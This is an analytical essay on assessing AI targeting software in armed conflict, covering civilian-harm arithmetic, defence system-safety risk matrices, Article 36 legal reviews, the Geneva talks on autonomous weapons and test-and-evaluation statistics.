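Suppose a family of five is driving a van along an empty road, two kilometres from the nearest house, and the software labels the van a missile carrier. The hazard area contains no protected building, and the van is not on the no-strike list, which mostly records fixed sites. The estimate is therefore zero civilian casualties, but the strike kills all five people when carried out as planned.

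An impact assessment has to include deaths from strikes on wrong targets, which a collateral damage estimate omits. If *b* is the expected number of bystander deaths per strike, *q* the chance that the target is wrong, and *m* the number of civilians who die at a wrong target, then expected civilian deaths per strike are *b* + *q* × *m*. With *b* at 0.5, *q* at 25 per cent and *m* at 3, the total is 1.25, but the collateral damage estimate is only 0.5. Investigators could correct *b* by comparing past estimates with actual deaths, but to estimate *q* they would also have to record which targets were wrong.

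### Estimating how many targets are wrong

As in the earlier example of a strike, most of the software's flags can be wrong when real targets are rare. Suppose the launcher software screens 10,000 objects, of which 200 are lawful targets. It flags 90 per cent of the targets (180) and 3 per cent of the other 9,800 objects (294), so only 38 per cent of its 474 flags are right. An assessment also has to estimate how many of the wrong flags get past the human checkers.

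Suppose human checkers then remove 80 per cent of the false flags and none of the correct ones. About 59 false flags remain alongside the 180 correct ones, so a quarter of the approved targets are wrong. A buyer told only that the software wrongly flags 3 per cent of harmless objects, and that people catch most of those errors, would probably expect a much smaller share.

It gets worse as targets become rarer, even if the software and the checkers perform exactly as before.

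| Lawful targets among 10,000 objects | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | False flags left after checking | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 270 | 77% | 54 | 6% |
| 200 | 180 | 294 | 38% | 59 | 25% |
| 50 | 45 | 299 | 13% | 60 | 57% |
| 20 | 18 | 299 | 6% | 60 | 77% |

The number of correct flags falls, but the number of false flags hardly changes because nearly all the objects in every row are harmless. A force could see this happen during a single campaign. In the first week, launchers are plentiful and most approved strikes hit real ones. By the third month, the enemy has lost or hidden most of them, and the same software mostly flags trucks.

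For other cases, let *p* be the share of objects that are lawful targets, *t* the share of those targets that the software flags, *f* the share of other objects that it flags, and *c* the share of false flags that checkers miss. If the checkers reject no real targets, the share of approved targets that are wrong is (1 − *p*)*fc* ÷ [*pt* + (1 − *p*)*fc*]. Testers can measure *t* and *f*, but they have to estimate *p* from intelligence about the area, and the estimate may be little better than a guess. The assessment should therefore show the result for several values of *p*.

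The value of *c* is also doubtful, because people may rely too much on software that is usually right. If the checkers in the first example remove only half of the false flags, 147 remain and 45 per cent of approved targets are wrong.

Averaging can also obscure which people are most at risk. Suppose all 294 false flags occur within a group of 400 long trucks. Each truck then has about a 74 per cent chance of being flagged and a 15 per cent chance of being approved as a target, while people in small cars face almost no risk from these errors. The list of exposed people can prompt testers to try the software on local drilling rigs before deployment.

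### Ranking the risks and deciding who accepts them

An assessment may list dozens of hazards, so officials need a way to rank them. The usual American method comes from *System Safety* (2012), a Department of Defense standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, which the Department of the Air Force (2026) still cites in its safety rules. A program first plans how it will manage hazards, then identifies them, assesses their risks, and finds possible ways to reduce those risks. It puts some of these measures into effect, verifies that they work, obtains formal acceptance of the remaining risk, and keeps the record up to date for as long as the system exists.

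The program assesses a risk by combining a severity category with a probability level. Catastrophic severity covers a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. Critical severity includes permanent partial disability, or injuries that may hospitalize at least three people. Marginal severity includes an injury that causes someone to miss at least one day of work, and negligible severity covers anything less. The probabilities below are examples from an appendix, and programs may replace them with their own.

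| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: at least 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: below 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

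A risk stays in the table until the hazard no longer exists. In the launcher example, the probability is frequent because a quarter of the approved targets are wrong, and the severity is catastrophic because striking one of them could kill someone. Together, these ratings make the risk high.

The risk rating depends on what the program counts. At 59 wrong approvals per 10,000 objects screened, the probability is "occasional" and the risk is rated high. If each object appears in 100 video frames, the same errors come to 59 per million frames. The probability becomes "remote" and the rating drops to serious, although the number of deaths is the same. The standard requires programs to document their numerical definitions of probability, so a reviewer has a chance to notice when the choice of unit has lowered the rating. For civilian harm, the best unit is probably the approved strike, reported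 alongside the expected monthly total.

The matrix is also coarse. It rates a strike that kills one person and a strike that kills 60 in a market as catastrophic, so the assessment needs a separate estimate of the number of deaths. The "remote" level runs from one in a thousand to one in a million because, according to a briefing from NDIA, an American defence-industry association, a committee had too few levels for even steps. The briefing traces one in a million to the munitions field, where it seemed suitably unattainable.

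The Department of Defense considers the odds of a software failure hard to estimate and impossible to base on historical data, so its standard sets the amount of checking by how bad the harm could be and how much control the software has. Software that could kill without anyone able to intervene needs analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code, and in-depth safety tests. A tool that only informs an officer needs no code analysis and sometimes no design analysis. Reading the code reveals little about a neural network anyway, since its behaviour comes mostly from training data. If a program under time pressure omits required work, its manager may seek formal acceptance of the higher risk instead of paying to have the work done.

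The standard is more helpful on choosing measures, which it ranks from best to worst: a design that removes the hazard, a design that reduces it, protective devices, warnings, and procedures and training. For risks that could kill, a program should avoid relying on procedures and training alone. An instruction to "check each target carefully" is therefore among the weakest measures. The following record, for the launcher software, includes a stronger one.

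| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The software mistakes drilling rigs for launchers |
| Possible harm | A strike kills the crew and people nearby |
| Initial risk | A quarter of approved targets are wrong: frequent, catastrophic, high |
| Measure | The tool shows no flag until a second type of sensor confirms launch tubes |
| Evidence | In a trial with local trucks, the second sensor removed three quarters of false flags and no correct ones |
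| Remaining risk | About 8 per cent of approved targets are wrong: probable, catastrophic, high |
| Decision | Name, date, reasons and conditions |

The second sensor cuts false approvals from 59 to 15, if the checkers still catch 80 per cent of the false flags that reach them, but the rating stays "high". An official who saw only the ratings might conclude that the sensor was a waste of money. Seeing the numbers would show the official how much the sensor reduced false approvals, though they might still refuse the system.

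Under the standard, a representative of the system's users must agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk, but civilians who live below the drone have no such representative. In September 2023, the Pentagon amended the standard to address civilian harm. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) lists a new definition, a commitment in the foreword and a mention of civilian-harm requirements among those that programs must identify. The plan behind the amendment gave examples such as aborting a weapon after launch or adjusting the size of its explosion. These could save bystanders, but an abort would save the family in the van only if someone noticed the mistake in time.

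### What nobody can forecast

All these estimates depend on the conditions of use resembling those of the test, but a new city may have different trucks, clothes, roofs and dust. Kapusta and colleagues note that testers often need more data than they can feasibly collect, so some foreseeable conditions go untested. Systems can also fail in ways that seem strange to people. Kwik cites an experiment in which researchers laid a grey texture over a picture of a tabby cat. Image classifiers identified it as an elephant, though people still saw a cat. Makers of driverless cars can reduce surprises by asking for clearer road signs, but armies can rarely make a battlefield easier for their systems to interpret.

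The enemy also adapts. It needs to find only one weakness in the software, and the defender may not know that the weakness exists. If the enemy starts moving rockets in vegetable lorries, updating the software to flag such lorries will also endanger farmers. An assessor can predict that the enemy will try something, but can seldom usefully estimate the probability of a tactic that nobody has invented yet.

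Tempo is easier to model, but an assessment can easily omit it. If the army screens 40,000 objects a month instead of 10,000, with everything else unchanged, wrong approvals rise from 59 to 235. But the checkers would also have four times as many flags to examine. If haste reduces the share of false flags they catch from 80 to 60 per cent, wrong approvals reach 470. Repeated screening also raises the risk to each person. A truck with a 3 per cent chance of being falsely flagged in each daily scan has a 60 per cent chance of being falsely flagged at least once in 30 days, if the errors are independent.

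In the Asser Institute's paper on iterative assessment, Kwik proposes treating every approval as provisional. Reviewers would keep actively collecting evidence from operations after the system is fielded, and could revise an earlier conclusion without long delay. This goes further than a rule that calls for a new review when the software or its mission changes. In Kwik's examples of the drone and the chatbot, people learned about a flaw that had been there from the start, even though neither the system nor its surroundings had changed.

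Units in the field also have to act before they understand the cause. In the drone example, platoons share their reports and notice that the victims are local civilians, but they do not yet know that a clothing pattern is responsible. Kwik considers it reasonable for a commander to stop using the drone, to use it only after confirming that no local civilians are nearby, or to keep it for defence where none are present. Continuing to fly it after checking only for distinctive clothing would be unreasonable, because nobody has yet confirmed that clothing is the cause. Kwik recommends suspending the chatbot, and retiring it for further tests even after engineers discover that it responds to urgency, because it may also respond to anger or desperation.

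Kwik acknowledges that iterative assessment is a recommendation, not a clear legal duty, and that it takes staff, communications and surveillance that commanders may want for other work. A formal re-review would probably take longer than the month in which the deaths occurred, so units need the power to act first. The approach also assumes good faith. Perhaps the strongest objection is that it does little for the first victims, whose deaths provide the information used to protect others.

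An assessment can state in advance what results would prove it wrong. Suppose it forecasts that no more than 1 in 100 approved targets will be wrong, and a careful check of the first 50 strikes finds three wrong ones. If the forecast were right, the chance of finding three or more would be at most about 1.4 per cent. If the assessment had set a written limit of two wrong targets, the third would automatically suspend the system, without any argument over whether three errors make a pattern.

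### Comparing the system with the alternative

Refusing a system can also lead to deaths. If a force keeps firing unguided shells at a town because an assessment has delayed a more precise weapon, the comparison should include the people those shells kill. The Field Artillery Association's *The Emergence of Armed Drones and Today’s Collateral Damage Problem* argues that armed drones have already reduced civilian casualties dramatically. Even if that is right, it supports the use of precise weapons, not of AI that selects targets, since a precise weapon would only have made the death of the family in the van more certain.

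Guyot and Moyes (2026) take the opposite view in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, written for the campaign group Article 36. They want states to stop using AI to recommend targets until international rules are in place. They argue that the technology has so far led to more attacks with little human evaluation, and that imagined benefits should not outweigh the harm seen in real conflicts. The second point seems right as a rule about evidence, because a developer's forecast is weaker evidence than a record of actual deaths. It is less helpful when a fair trial has measured a real benefit.

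A fair comparison between an AI system and the existing method covers the same kinds of target, in the same place, over the same period. It counts harm to bystanders and wrongly identified targets for both, since people without AI also mistake vans for missile carriers. It also allows for poor records. If a force has rarely investigated deaths from its existing method, that method will look safer than it is, and a well-tested AI system will look worse by comparison.

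The assessment should give total civilian deaths as well as the rate per strike. Suppose the existing method kills 0.6 civilians per strike and the new one 0.3. At 100 strikes a month, the new system saves 30 lives a month. But if it finds targets so quickly that the force carries out 300 strikes, 90 civilians die each month instead of 60. Supporters may reply that the extra strikes would end the fighting sooner or stop rockets from hitting another town. That could be true, but it is a separate forecast and needs its own evidence.

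The force also has alternatives besides the existing method. It could wait for a clearer view, or not strike at all. It could use the same software to look for civilians near targets that people have already identified, where a false alarm would usually delay a strike rather than kill someone. If the force still wants the software to find targets, it can first run the software alongside the existing method for a few months without basing any strike on the results. Staff would compare the software's flags with what officers found by other means.

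## Legal review of AI weapons and targeting software

A weapon that does well in an impact assessment may still be unlawful. For example, a 1995 protocol bans lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, even though such a weapon might kill nobody. In a legal review, a state checks whether the law lets it use a new weapon and, if so, within what limits. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a state that has joined the protocol and studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances".

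Each state reviews its own weapons. During the drafting of the protocol, some governments proposed an international body to judge new weapons, but the idea did not win wide support, according to *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (Lieber Institute, 2025), by weapons law specialists Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja.

### Which states review their weapons

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 article that put the number of countries known to conduct reviews at fewer than 20. Other governments may review weapons in secret, since governments tend to classify the results. A party that buys all its weapons abroad must still review them, because Article 36 also covers acquisition. The buyer may not simply rely on a legal opinion from the seller or another state.

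States outside the protocol might still have to review weapons under customary law, the rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it. Buchan explains that such a duty is hard to establish because, when nearly every state has joined a treaty, few outsiders remain whose behaviour could show that the rule exists independently of the treaty. Supporters can point to the protocol's wide membership and to a similar duty in a declaration of 1868. But many parties seem to ignore the duty, and the only outsiders known to conduct reviews, Israel and the United States, have not accepted that custom obliges them to. The United States has said that it does not regard Article 36 as custom. Assaad and Dorsey think the duty is arguably customary, but the evidence looks weak.

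Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions may be a better basis. It requires states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the conventions. The International Committee of the Red Cross reads this as requiring legal reviews, and Buchan agrees that a state must at least check a weapon against the law of war before fielding it. Goussac and Liivoja, in *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (2026), add that the article is not limited to weapons, means and methods of warfare, or to the period before use. It may therefore suit software that changes after fielding better than Article 36 does.

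American policy has required legal reviews of weapons since 1974, according to Wood and Hamilton's *Winning by the Rules* (2026). The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* notes that a current directive covers all new or modified weapons. This legal review is separate from the senior review under Directive 3000.09.

### What counts as a weapon, means or method

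A weapon is something people can use to carry out an attack, including the parts the attack depends on, such as the targeting sensor in a missile. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome air defence as a single weapon system because an unbroken series of steps leads from spotting a rocket to intercepting it. A means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. A method of warfare is a general way of fighting, such as attacking with swarms of drones, not one unit's tactics on a particular day.

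The term "means" matters most for software that only makes recommendations. Buchan applies it to Gospel, which proposes buildings as targets, Lavender, which marks people as suspected fighters, and Where's Daddy?, which tracks them to their homes. On this reading, all three need a review because they help people choose what to attack, even though a person makes the final decision, while software that only helps a ship navigate would not need one. But the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so its lawyers might never see a target-ranking tool unless someone treats it as part of a weapon.

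In their Lieber Institute article, Goussac and Liivoja favour a "functional approach", also proposed by the lawyer Damian Copeland, that puts less emphasis on how software is labelled. Reviewers list what the software does, identify which of those functions international law regulates, and check whether a force can comply. Under this approach, an office language model needs a review if staff begin using it to draft target lists, because its output then influences whom a force attacks.

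### Working through a review

Article 36 does not prescribe a method. A committee, a single official or even a commander with a legal adviser may carry out the review, though Buchan doubts that a commander in the field could get the technical help needed to review an AI system.

The loitering munition from the sorting example has a mode that attacks any tank of a certain model inside a box on a map. To review that mode, the lawyers first write down its normal or expected use, because a review does not have to consider every possible misuse. They then look for a rule that specifically bans or restricts this kind of weapon before going on to the general rules.

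| Test | Question | Answer for the munition |
|---|---|---|
| Specific bans | Does a treaty or custom ban or restrict this kind of weapon? | No specific ban covers autonomous munitions, but an incendiary warhead would bring in extra rules |
| Unnecessary suffering | Would it hurt fighters more than its military purpose requires? | This depends on the warhead and hardly at all on the software |
| Indiscriminate effect | Can its users direct it at a military target and limit its effects? | This depends on how often it mistakes other vehicles for tanks, and whether it stays inside the box |
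| Rules on targeting | Can a commander still distinguish, weigh the harm and take precautions? | A bus may enter the box after launch, when nobody is watching |
| Other international law | Does its use affect human rights or the environment, for example? | Storing video of everyone in the box may interfere with their privacy |

The software matters most for the legal tests of indiscriminate effect and targeting, and lawyers cannot apply either without engineers. Article 36 sets no error rate above which a weapon becomes unlawful. The lawyers need to know how the developer trained the software, what the warhead does, how the munition behaves when something goes wrong, and what results testing and computer modelling produced for each set of conditions.

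Suppose a munition misidentifies the target in 39 of 1,000 trials, or 3.9 per cent. It makes 19 errors in 950 trials in clear weather (2 per cent) and 20 errors in 50 trials in rain (40 per cent). A lawyer who sees only the overall figure might approve the munition for any weather.

With the full figures, the lawyer could approve it for clear weather only. Legal reviews can end in rejection, approval, or approval with restrictions, and the last is probably the most useful for AI. Australia's guide lets reviewers find a weapon "generally lawful" and add "employment considerations" for its use. Buchan's example is an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun that can tell fighters from civilians at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, but not at high speed on rough ground in a storm. The lawyers could give commanders a checklist of conditions to confirm before sending it out.

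A restriction works only if the people using the weapon know about it and can follow it. A soldier can easily follow "Do not launch in rain" but has to guess how to apply "Use only where recognition is reliable". Several participants at an expert meeting that Australia convened in Sydney in 2023 wanted users and their legal advisers to know which operating conditions, command arrangements and threats reviewers had assumed. An adviser could then tell whether a new mission needs another review or just ordinary legal advice.

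### What AI makes harder

Goussac and Liivoja argue that the legality of much military AI depends more on the circumstances of use than on the design. Lawyers can learn most of what they need to know about a rifle by examining it, but the same recognition software might be lawful over an empty desert and unlawful over a market. A good review of such software therefore describes the conditions for lawful use instead of giving a simple yes or no.

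Opacity is harder to resolve. Buchan worries that a system may distinguish fighters from civilians well in tests although nobody can explain how, so that its compliance is "more luck than judgement". This may undervalue test results, since success in thousands of realistic trials is unlikely to be luck under those conditions. But the developer cannot tell whether the system would also succeed in a city with different vehicles, because nobody knows which features of the image it relies on. An enemy may also have tampered with the training data in a way that ordinary tests do not reveal.

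Buchan would require engineers to satisfy the lawyers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the lawyers may restrict it to defence, stable surroundings or use under direct human control. If those limits are impossible or inadequate, they may have to reject it. This is a sensible way to handle doubt, but it requires lawyers who can recognise a weak technical answer and a ministry willing to give up a weapon it has already paid for.

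The evidence needed for a legal review often belongs to a company. Trade secrets, fear of liability and classification can keep test data from the state, which remains responsible for the review. In the Lieber Institute article, Goussac and Liivoja advise governments to plan early how they will get industry's data and expertise, and to fit legal reviews into their faster purchasing procedures. For example, a ministry could write access to test data into the contract, since it has less leverage after it has paid.

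Their advice previews *Good Practices in the Legal Review of Weapons*, a guide they prepared with four colleagues. They also recommend treating the review as one input to a larger decision. If it finds the expected use unlawful, that should override any advice in favour of the system, but a finding that the use is lawful should not compel anyone to buy it, because technical or ethical advisers may still object.

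Governments have begun to compare their legal review procedures. After the 2023 meeting and another in Sydney in 2024, Australia convened a third in Geneva in March 2025, where officials presented their national practices, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). A state with no review procedure could copy one from these meetings, but sharing is voluntary and participants cannot check whether other states follow the procedures they present.

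### When an update needs a new review

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, but developers may retrain a recognition model many times after lawyers approve it. Australia intends to continue legal review throughout an autonomous weapon's life. Buchan thinks the law requires less, and that an existing weapon becomes new only after a material change. If engineers make a drone lighter to save fuel, the old review still holds. If they alter software that defends a state's networks so that it pursues attackers into the attackers' networks, the state needs a new review. A state also needs a new review when its legal obligations change, even if the weapon stays the same.

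Cyber weapons raised the question of when a modified weapon needs a new legal review earlier, because their users often tailor them to one target and alter them during hostilities. Vestner and Borgesano, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), propose borrowing a standard from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert manual on the law of cyber operations. Under that standard, "significant changes" call for a new review, but "minor changes" with no effect on what the tool does in operations do not. They admit that the two are hard to distinguish. They also recommend the German practice of reviewing cyber tools alongside the planning of an operation, when military lawyers already know the target and the precautions.

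The comparison with cyber weapons has a weakness. A programmer can often see what a changed line of code will do, but Wood and Hamilton point out that small changes to a model's data or training can shift its behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. The amount of new code or data is therefore a poor guide to whether a change is minor. Engineers would have to run the same tests before and after each update and show the lawyers what changed.

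They should also compare each update with the version the lawyers approved, not just with the previous one. Suppose each of ten updates raises the rate at which the munition mistakes buses for tanks by a tenth. No single update looks significant, but the rate climbs from 2 per cent to about 5.2 per cent. A written limit of, say, 3 per cent would trigger a new review at the fifth update.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems, instead calls for review of changes with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. In Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the group, the campaign coalition asked it to delete "significant" because states could read the word too permissively. Under the coalition's version, a lighter airframe would still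 need no review, but almost any retraining of the recognition software would. That may be right for a weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, if reviewers can keep up with the retraining.

All these tests for updates could miss a change of use like Maven's shift to targeting, which Assaad and Dorsey say should trigger a fresh review.

### Whether Lavender and Gospel could pass

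Assaad and Dorsey's claim that Lavender and Gospel could in principle pass a legal review depends on separating a tool from the way people use it. On paper, the software suggests a target, analysts check it and an officer decides. A lawyer might find nothing unlawful in any of those steps. In use, a person still approves every strike, but a long queue of suggestions leaves little time for the check that the lawyers relied on, as with the officer who had six minutes for each target.

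Buchan says that legal review has to consider a system's expected use and can attach conditions to that use. Where's Daddy? is designed to find people at home, so reviewers can foresee the danger to families and neighbours before anyone uses it. Buchan says that its review must require a careful estimate of civilian harm before each attack, and must require commanders to consider waiting until fewer civilians are present or using a smaller munition. By the same reasoning, a review of Lavender could set a minimum time for checking each target, based partly on the system's measured error rate.

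The dispute is partly about what counts as misuse. If an army buys software to produce many targets, that is its expected use, and a review that assumes only a few targets has not assessed that use. Lavender and Gospel could more easily pass a review of the software alone than one that also covered the staff, the workload and the pressure to strike. Even if a review sets conditions, such as a minimum checking time, a commander can ignore them, and if the review is secret, nobody outside will know they existed. Approving the tool also would not make any particular strike lawful.

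### Bringing lawyers in earlier

A review that covers staff and workload as well as software takes longer, and developers already complain about the wait. Wood and Hamilton argue that testing a model can take longer than building its successor. If a company finishes a new version every two weeks and a review takes twelve weeks, the lawyers approve a version that is six releases old. Any fault they find may also affect everything built on that version.

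Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies while engineers are still designing the system. For example, an adviser could tell the engineers in the first month that the lawyers will want separate error rates for rain and clear weather, which is much easier to arrange then than a year later. Wood and Hamilton expect the same evidence to serve the legal review, the senior policy review and testing. They do not call this a complete solution, and they warn against simply cutting the rules.

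The plan should reduce the time lost to avoidable mistakes, but it cannot shorten a trial that requires a month of testing in bad weather. The advisers would also not be fully independent. The company would choose when to consult them, so it could leave them out of an awkward meeting. An adviser who has spent a year helping to design a weapon may also be reluctant to call it unlawful. A ministry could reduce both risks by having a different lawyer, with access to the adviser's notes and the engineers, decide the final review.

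### Essential but insufficient

In July 2026, Goussac and Liivoja described legal reviews as "essential but insufficient". They consider reviews essential partly because the law requires them. This requirement is clear for parties to Additional Protocol I and at least arguable for other states. They also argue that reviews build confidence between states. No international inspectors check military AI the way they check chemical weapons, so a national review is the main way for a state to show that it can use a system lawfully.

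The argument about confidence is weaker in practice. When a government publishes its procedure, as Australia has done, others can see how it reviews weapons but not whether it reviewed a particular drone, what the lawyers found or whether anyone followed their advice. Goussac and Liivoja accept that states have good reasons to keep results secret and ask only for openness about the process, which may reassure an ally but probably not an enemy.

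They call reviews insufficient partly because of the technical problems above, but mainly because a review applies existing law and cannot settle what the law should be. Lawyers disagree, for example, about the Martens Clause, an old treaty provision that protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Some treat it as a separate test that a weapon must pass, while Buchan thinks it only helps to interpret other rules. Two careful reviewers with the same test results could therefore disagree about whether a weapon that chooses which people to kill is lawful.

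Human control raises a similar difficulty. Bruun and colleagues report that Austria, Pakistan and the Red Cross argue that the law of war already implies a requirement for human control and judgement. The United States regards human control and judgement as useful guidance, not an existing legal requirement. An Austrian reviewer might therefore have to reject a weapon that an American reviewer could approve, and more testing would not resolve the disagreement. Goussac and Liivoja seem right that only states can supply the missing rule.

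### What states have agreed in Geneva

States have discussed rules on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons. The expert group's December 2025 draft said that states "should" conduct legal reviews of autonomous weapons and encouraged them to exchange practices voluntarily. Stop Killer Robots wanted that whole section to be binding. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reports that the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70 at the March 2026 session. The United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

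The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records states' differing views of the report. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs had been removed, but wanted to negotiate a protocol from what remained. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and wanted each state to decide how to keep human control.

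On 21 November 2026, the convention's 128 parties agreed to develop an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years. They will decide whether it should be binding after drafting it. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the parties chose the word "elaborate" because some governments objected to "negotiate". Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, and to a consensus rule. Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Switzerland, which presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted it.

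A binding protocol could extend the duty of legal review to states that are not party to Additional Protocol I, if they joined the new protocol. A voluntary text would leave those states free to change their policy on legal review. Neither would necessarily cover targeting software. The December draft covers only weapons that identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, so it would not cover a system like Lavender, whose suggestions go to a person for approval.

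## Testing: how much evidence is enough

A lawyer can restrict a munition to clear weather only if someone has counted its errors in clear weather and in rain. Test and evaluation measures a system's performance and safety. TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation) adds verification, which checks that engineers built the system to specification, and validation, which checks that it suits the job. Testers cannot try every street, season and enemy, so at some point they have to stop and state how bad the system could still be. For the failure rates that matter in war, they often need more trials than the budget allows.

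### From a folder of images to a real unit

Testing usually starts with the software alone. Testers run the recognition model on labelled images that were not used to train it and count its mistakes. They can get through thousands of images in an afternoon, so this is the quickest way to compare two versions or to find errors they share, such as misidentifying drilling rigs. But the model must later run on the drone's small computer, often in compressed form, and compression can change its outputs. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for operational tests of AI, requires testers to consider that effect.

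The manual also divides the data into four sets. Developers train the model on the first, tune it with the second, and share the third with the testers so that both sides score results in the same way. The testers keep the fourth to themselves. It shares no examples with the other sets and includes conditions that are new to the model. A developer who could see those images might tune the model to them, even without meaning to, which would raise the score without making the model better in the field.

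In simulation, engineers can fly a munition through a modelled town 50,000 times overnight, testing every possible second at which a bus could enter the target area. This is the only safe way to explore some dangerous combinations. But simulation cannot reveal anything that nobody put into the model, such as the way real dust scatters light at dusk. Carroll Quade, then acting head of the Pentagon's operational test office, wrote in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that live testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible". Quade therefore wants more simulation, but also wants testers to keep comparing its predictions with physical tests.

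Field trials test the real machine on a range, in real weather and usually with a dummy warhead. They are good at exposing faults in how the parts work together. Manson, a Bloomberg journalist, recounts one in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*. An autonomous boat under tow accidentally switched into autonomous mode, capsized the boat towing it and turned towards the captain in the water. The team stopped the test and wrote new safety procedures. A simulation would have caught this only if an engineer had thought to model the tow. Field trials are slow, though, and a range has no civilians unless the testers bring in people to play them.

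In an operational test, an ordinary unit uses the system for its normal work. For a targeting tool, that work runs from the first detection to the strike. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes public demonstrations in which a user selects a target that the AI has detected, compares the available weapons by time, distance and fuel, and orders the attack. A detection score covers only the first of those actions. The Pentagon's manual requires testers to assess whether users can predict what the system will do, and whether they notice and react when it does something else.

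Testers can measure how many false flags get past the checkers by slipping known wrong targets in among the real proposals and counting how many the officers approve. The result would replace the guess in the impact assessment. That guess matters a good deal, since Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reports that one officer described agreeing with Maven's detections in a rapid rhythm of "Accept. Accept. Accept." The test is still limited because the officers know that nobody will die, and deliberate attack and operator stress need separate tests.

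### What the Pentagon's guidance covers

The manual took effect in December 2024 and is the most detailed public procedure for operational tests of American military AI. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It does not cover generative AI, so it does not apply when officers ask a language model for a list of targets. It also excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The Pentagon intends to add both when methods for testing them mature.

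The manual also rarely mentions civilians. Its examples of what safe design should protect are users, equipment and other systems. Testers must evaluate the consequences of possible errors, so they can still take civilian deaths into account, but a team short of time could satisfy much of the manual with accuracy figures and a survey of operators.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) offers advice rather than rules for testing during development. It says comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, because a small change in input can alter the output and because results from one test are hard to generalise to another. It recommends, among other steps, that testers join while engineers are still designing the system and that requirements be testable. For example, "recognises military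 vehicles reliably" is too vague to test, and could be replaced with "mistakes no more than 1 in 100 buses for a launcher, in daylight, from 2,000 metres". A separate Department of Defense guidebook (2025) covers autonomous systems.

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that as of March 2026 the Pentagon planned to revise its weapon-testing policies by the end of the year. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, faces a proposed cut of two thirds. It wants to merge the separate rounds of testing by contractors, developers and operational testers, and to draw on data from early use in operations. Merging would avoid repeating the same trial three times, but it would also give more weight to results from the company that sells the system. If early operations supply the missing evidence, people living near the first targets would be exposed to a system that has not been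 fully tested.

### The zero-failure rule

Testers often ask how many trials in a row a system must pass before they can trust it. Let *p* be the highest failure rate they can tolerate, and suppose the system is exactly that bad. Its chance of passing one trial is 1 − *p*, and its chance of passing *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The testers want that chance to be small. If *C* is the confidence they want, such as 95 per cent, they need

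(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln(1 − *C*). Since ln(1 − *p*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, and the smallest number of trials that will do is

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 100 takes 299 trials without a failure, because ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = −2.9957 / −0.01005 ≈ 298.1, which is rounded up. For a rate below 1 in 1,000, it takes 2,995. At this confidence level, dividing 3 by the failure rate *p* is close enough for mental arithmetic.

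| Failure rate to rule out | Trials at 90% confidence | Trials at 95% | Trials at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Confidence of 95 per cent means that a weapon with a failure rate of 1 in 100 or worse would pass this test at most 5 times in 100. It does not mean that there is a 95 per cent chance the weapon is safe.

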